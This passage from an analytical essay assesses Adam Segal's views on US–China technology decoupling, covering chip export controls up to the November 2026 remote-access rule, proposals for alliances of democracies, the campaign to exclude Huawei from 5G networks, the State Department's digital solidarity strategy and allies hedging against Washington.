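In a second line of research, *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) counted how often Chinese and American patents cited each other between 2000 and 2021. The two systems would count as fully integrated if inventors in each country cited the other's patents as often as their own, and as fully separate if they never cited the other's.

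By this measure, the two countries grew steadily closer throughout the period, even as politicians began to talk of decoupling. China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined. In fields where the two countries were further apart, Chinese companies took out more patents but were less profitable and less productive, which Han and colleagues describe as "reinventing the wheel". There was little effect on American companies.

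That last result counts against Segal's assumption that the United States would lose more, but it is inconclusive because the data end before the 2022 chip controls and patent data don't capture scientists who decided not to come. The Entity List made sanctioned Chinese firms and their customers less profitable and less innovative, but it led firms that supplied the sanctioned sectors to become more productive and do more original research.

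### From the chip controls to the November 2026 rules

Segal forecast in 2020 that a new president would keep Trump's aims but change the means. He was right about Biden, though if anything he underestimated the change. Trump had mostly targeted individual companies, but in October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. A few weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The administration was now trying to slow China down on a scale that Segal had doubted was feasible.

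Biden combined it with spending at home, as Segal had expected. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $280 billion for research and chip manufacturing. In January 2025, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide.

The second Trump administration's policy is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In September it extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but by November it had suspended that extension as its part of the truce with Beijing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

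In January 2026 Washington also began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, after Trump met Xi and Nvidia lobbied for months. It approved ten Chinese buyers and put a 25 percent tariff on chips shipped through the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in the quarter that ended in late October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Even after Washington loosened this control, the trade did not recover, because China was also separating by then.

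The United States then tightened its controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but brings back part of its approach of controlling chips beyond China.

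Segal was right about the direction across three presidential terms, and Morrison Foerster see the same long-term trend, "albeit in fits and starts." Congress is pushing the same way. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators want power to review chip licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Segal's forecast gave little hint that a president would use controls to bargain, though Trump's reversal on ZTE in 2018 had been a fairly clear warning. Henry Farrell pointed to that habit at the Brookings panel and thought Hillary Clinton would have been more consistently hawkish.

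Segal's complaint about coordination seems even better supported. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's own export control office, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. The Treasury secretary had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid upsetting Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes a senior Commerce official pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

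### Where to draw the line

In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment report on technological decoupling, Jon Bateman tried to supply the detail that Segal's principle lacked. He divided the American debate into restrictionists, who wanted broad separation, cooperationists, who wanted to preserve most ties, and centrists, among whom he placed himself. He then asked how much good restrictions would do for each aim they might serve, such as keeping a military edge, limiting espionage or preventing sabotage in a crisis. His method was a more systematic version of Segal's answer about Huawei. When the October 2022 chip controls appeared, Bateman wrote in Foreign Policy that the restrictionists had won.

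The restrictionists have a good argument, and AI has strengthened it. Under Segal's test, officials must identify particular technologies with particular risks, but computing power is useful for almost everything. The same data centre can run a shopping assistant one day and train a hacking system the next, and an export official cannot tell which from the shipping papers. Narrow rules also leave gaps. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, argues that Washington has accepted that controlling the movement of chips is not enough. She expects the next weak point to be data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are buying the best American chips and have close ties to China, and she wants oversight of the people and systems that can use them.

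The cost to American firms does not refute this argument. Crosignani and colleagues mention a 2024 economic model in which, after accounting for technology transfer, comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave the United States better off overall. If AI is progressing fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter, as Chris McGuire believes, it may be reasonable to accept some suppliers' losses.

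Segal's reply has to be inferred, but he would probably accept strict controls on AI chips, including rented ones, because they are a specific technology with obvious military uses. In 2019 he objected mainly to adding more technologies to the list, which is different from closing loopholes around one technology. He would be more likely to object if officials applied the same reasoning to Chinese students, ordinary software or research in general.

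He would probably also ask about the side effects of the November rule. In 2019 he told Clarke that the United States needed a coalition broad enough to set the norms for new technologies, and he hoped it would include Brazil, India and Indonesia. Washington has now put two of those three on a list of countries it considers likely to let chips reach China.

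## Did Segal think an alliance of democracies could succeed where American controls could not?

Segal did not expect either American controls or an alliance of democracies to stop China's rise in technology. But he wanted allies to help make a few narrow controls work, because China can get around controls that only one country applies. He also thought allies could give the United States a research base and a market big enough to compete with China's.

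Segal told Stewart in 2019 that "there's no way we're ever going to beat China on scale," because Beijing would always spend more. China still spent less than the United States on research and development in 2017. Manyika and colleagues, in the task force report, put its spending that year at $254 billion, about 45 percent of the American total, or 88 percent after adjusting for purchasing power. They expected China to overtake the United States some time after 2030, but argued that Washington would not have to match Beijing dollar for dollar because it had allies to call on.

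Segal told Clarke that the European Union had similar concerns about Chinese technology policy, and that Washington's failure to build a common strategy was probably the biggest weakness of its approach. The Trump administration had instead picked a trade fight with the Europeans.

The task force also doubted controls that America imposed alone because European, Israeli, Japanese and South Korean companies would sell to China if American ones could not. The report cited an estimate that new export controls could cost American firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in sales over five years, depending on how strict they were and how far other countries joined in. It used space technology as a cautionary example. Washington had restricted sales to China for three decades, but China still built its own satellite navigation system and landed a vehicle on the far side of the moon. American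 firms' share of the commercial satellite business fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent in 2018, though some of that decline may have had other causes.

Allies could also help shift the dispute from containment to trade rules. The task force wanted the United States to work with them in the World Trade Organization to press China to follow the organisation's rules and end discriminatory industrial policies. Chinese officials had seen the measures against Huawei as an attempt to contain their country. It is harder to dismiss a complaint about subsidies and market access as containment when the European Union and Japan make it too. But the task force also wanted these allies to coordinate export controls, which China could reasonably see as a broader effort to contain it.

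### The 2019 alliance proposal

The task force asked the State and Treasury Departments to create a technology alliance, with ten to fifteen members at first. It suggested the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, along with Estonia, Germany, India, Israel and Japan. The members would develop norms for AI and for how states behave in cyberspace, align their export controls and investment screening, and jointly research technologies such as batteries, semiconductors and quantum computing.

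The plan also reflected Segal's preference for narrow limits. The members would leave basic research uncontrolled and agree on where military uses of a technology begin. They would also invite Chinese agencies, universities and companies to join research on carbon capture, hydrogen and more resilient food supplies.

The suggested membership oddly leaves out South Korea, whose companies the task force expected to take customers from American firms, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed Washington in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. These restrictions were probably the most useful step any ally has taken to slow Chinese chipmaking, and they support Segal's view that controls need partners. But they required only a few governments to bargain over one type of product,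 without a standing alliance.

### The campaign against Huawei

Washington had already tried to organise its allies by asking them to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. By September 2019 Australia, Japan and New Zealand had agreed. Officials in France, Germany and Britain thought they could manage the risk by inspecting Huawei's equipment and code and keeping it at the edges of their networks. Huawei had signed forty 5G contracts and shipped 70,000 base stations to Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

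Price was a large part of the problem. State subsidies and a guaranteed share of the Chinese market helped Huawei sell good equipment for much less than its European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. Washington was therefore asking other countries to pay more for security, and no American company made the equipment that connects phones to the network.

Many governments also doubted that excluding Huawei would make them more secure. Segal told Stewart that a lot of third countries would expect someone to spy on them, "either the United States or China, or both," and would not care much which. Trump weakened the American case in June 2019 by agreeing to lift some of the sanctions on Huawei, which suggested to the task force that they had served economic interests more than security. The task force also objected to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's threat to share less intelligence with allies that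 used Huawei, since the United States received intelligence from them too.

The task force proposed American loans and loan guarantees to help developing countries afford Ericsson and Nokia equipment. For allies that would not accept a ban, it wanted shared standards for inspecting equipment, similar to those in a statement thirty countries had issued in Prague that May. These proposals were sensible answers to the objections Washington was hearing, but Britain changed its mind for a different reason. In July 2020 it ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, mainly because new American controls had cut Huawei off from its usual chips and British security officials could no longer vouch for the replacements. An export control succeeded there after diplomacy had failed, which counts against the view that allies respond best to persuasion.

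The European Union has since moved slowly in the same direction. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, trace its current plans to a "5G Security Toolbox" of 2020. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give mobile operators 36 months to phase out high-risk suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, the member governments wanted a more flexible deadline that took account of the level of risk, the state of each network and the available alternatives. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that the European Parliament had instead cut the period to two years, while Spain wanted four.

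Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reported a joint warning from the heads of 17 European telecoms companies that replacing equipment could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has good reason to publicise the warning, but the companies do have an interest in cheap equipment.

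By the end of November, the member states had reportedly dropped a power to name whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, notes that the power could have applied to any country outside the EU, which in principle includes the United States. Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Europe has therefore accepted much of Washington's 2019 argument about equipment, but it is much less willing to name China as the danger. Most of the remaining dispute about equipment is over the timetable and the cost.

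### Techno-democracies and the trouble with values

Writers often call the proposed partners "techno-democracies". The term comes from Jared Cohen, then at Google, and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. They used it in Foreign Affairs in October 2020, a month after Segal's essay on the tech cold war appeared there. In the opening passage, which appears in CNAS's *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), they argued that China had become America's technological peer, and that the advanced democracies' long history of working together gave them an advantage over autocracies. They proposed a group called the "T-12".

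The same month, a CNAS report (2020) recommended an alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the EU. This list includes the important chipmaking countries that Segal's task force had left out, but it omits India.

In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, written for CFR after the 2020 election, Feldstein explained why such a group might fail. A group of ten or twelve rich countries would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where the competition with China was taking place. Europe and the United States disagreed about privacy, regulation and the use of data. The EU held many of the relevant powers, so inviting two or three European governments would leave out the people who made the decisions. He also thought one group could not easily both hold back China's technology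 and promote democratic norms, because the two aims differ in scope and policymakers have limited time and resources.

Segal wanted the norms to reach well beyond the core members, and in 2019 he hoped they would draw in Brazil, India and Indonesia. A year later he told Huang that Washington should first settle its differences with Europe over privacy, where a recent ruling by the EU's top court had restricted the transfer of Europeans' data to the United States. It should then bring in "other multi-ethnic democracies", among which he now included South Africa, and only after that talk to China about regulating technology companies. In principle this plan deals with Feldstein's point about swing states, but it makes the later steps depend on a privacy agreement between Washington and Brussels, which had been hard to reach for years.

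Segal was also wary of making the contest one of values, and explained why in an October 2019 commentary for the *Geopolitics and Technology* series of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Washington had begun with complaints about security and economic competition, and had since added human rights and democracy. Signs of the change included that month's Xinjiang sanctions and officials' habit of treating Chinese technology companies as instruments of the Party.

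Segal did not deny that China's abuses were real, but he objected that a focus on values left little room for compromise and "essentially no limit to where the US will contest Chinese technology development." The two governments might reach a narrow deal over a particular chip or telephone network, though he thought their distrust of each other would make even that difficult. If Washington's complaint is that China is authoritarian, Beijing has nothing it could plausibly offer.

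This is in tension with the previous month's task force report, which said that the alliance should care about whether new technologies "reinforce or undermine democratic societies." The two positions are compatible if the allies use shared values to help decide who writes the rules, and specific risks to decide what to withhold from China. Segal did not make this distinction explicit, and an alliance that defines itself by democracy would find it hard to maintain.

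### Digital solidarity

Segal put some of these ideas into practice at the State Department. According to CFR, he led work on the international strategy of its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy while he was a senior adviser there. Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented the resulting *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* in May 2024. It centers on "digital solidarity", a willingness among partners to pursue shared goals, help one another build their abilities and support one another after cyberattacks.

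The department's three principles were to offer a positive vision of technology based on international law and human rights, to treat cybersecurity and economic development as one problem, and to use diplomacy across the whole digital system, from undersea cables to AI. It planned to work in four areas: building open and secure networks, agreeing on compatible rules for data, promoting responsible behaviour by states in cyberspace, and strengthening partners' defences. The model for the last area was the help given in 2023 to Costa Rica ($25 million) and Albania (more than $50 million) after serious cyberattacks.

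Several parts of the strategy seem to draw on lessons from the Huawei campaign. The department accepted that cost usually decides what countries buy, and it had $500 million from the CHIPS Act to support secure semiconductor supply chains and telecoms networks abroad. It also backed Open RAN, which uses standard connections so that a mobile operator can combine network parts from different suppliers. It advised against suppliers that an authoritarian government could control without independent courts to check it. Although that advice rests on a judgement about political systems, a country can apply it to one purchase at a time, which partly answers Segal's objection to a general contest of values.

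Blinken offered to work with "any country or actor" committed to open, safe and secure technology, so the offer was not limited to democracies. Segal described the aim to Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar, in January 2025 in the Hoover Institution's *Cyber Wars* (2025). He said the United States was better off when its allies' economies were innovative too, and that it would not be good if the ten leading AI companies were all American. He had tried out early drafts on officials in Singapore and Europe, who were mostly receptive.

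Segal contrasted digital solidarity with the digital and cyber sovereignty that Russia and China promote. But the strategy's criticism of digital sovereignty also covered governments that block foreign companies, restrict data flows or favour domestic suppliers, and the department noted that some close trade partners had threatened to shut out American cloud companies. CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?* counts the EU, with its emphasis on individual rights, among the powers that practise digital sovereignty. A European official could therefore see solidarity as a request to keep buying American products. CSIS also found few concrete steps for adapting the approach to different partners or for dealing with states that ignored the rules.

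Segal had his own regret, which was that the Biden administration had waited too long to talk directly to China about cyberspace.

Nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, Segal told Economy that he did not expect the new administration to keep digital solidarity or the work on AI governance. He hoped it would stay in an international initiative against ransomware, which other countries were increasingly leading. He thought Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, would want to keep funding efforts to steer countries away from Chinese infrastructure. That policy began under Trump's first administration, so its survival would not be much of a victory for the strategy. The strategy did lose USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the administration closed in 2025. The agency had used $8.45 million of public money to help investment funds and internet companies in poorer countries raise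 more than $300 million, on condition that they used secure equipment.

### Partners who hedge against Washington

By 2026 Segal was more worried about whether other countries would trust American technology at all. His CFR essay *The AI Balance of Power* described an AI world dominated by two countries. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of global GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power of linked AI chips, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three.

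The EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to change this by becoming strong in some part of the system, such as chips, data centres or energy. They also hope that using AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it. Many want AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems they depend on. Segal wondered whether such sovereignty was "more than a pipe dream" for them, let alone for poorer countries. If the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and power, and start to speed up their own development, the countries that are behind may never catch up.

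Segal warned that if Washington politicises its relations with American AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American AI and adopt it more slowly. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The designation appeared to Segal to be meant to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

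Commercial interest is the more familiar reason to doubt that allies will cooperate, and Segal's approach can address it fairly well. The task force knew that foreign companies would take the business that American ones gave up, so it wanted everyone to apply the same controls. Subsidies can cover some of the cost of switching suppliers. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions show that governments will sometimes accept losses for their own exporters, though the arguments over replacing Huawei show that this can take a long time.

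Distrust of Washington is harder to deal with, because it undermines the assumption that the United States will be the reliable member of the group. Segal saw a mild form of this distrust in 2019, among countries that expected both powers to spy on them. Those countries now have more reason to worry. The November 2026 chip rules restrict Brazil and Indonesia but spare American-owned buyers there, which gives both countries a fairly good reason to want AI sovereignty. Even a government that shares Washington's view of Huawei may not want to depend on American chips and models.

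Hedging makes a permanent alliance under American leadership less likely, but it still allows cooperation on particular problems. Europe's plans for its telecoms networks suggest that it will act against Chinese suppliers for its own reasons. Better relations between Washington and the AI companies would address only some of the reasons for hedging, since Segal also warned that the companies themselves could cut weaker countries off from computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.
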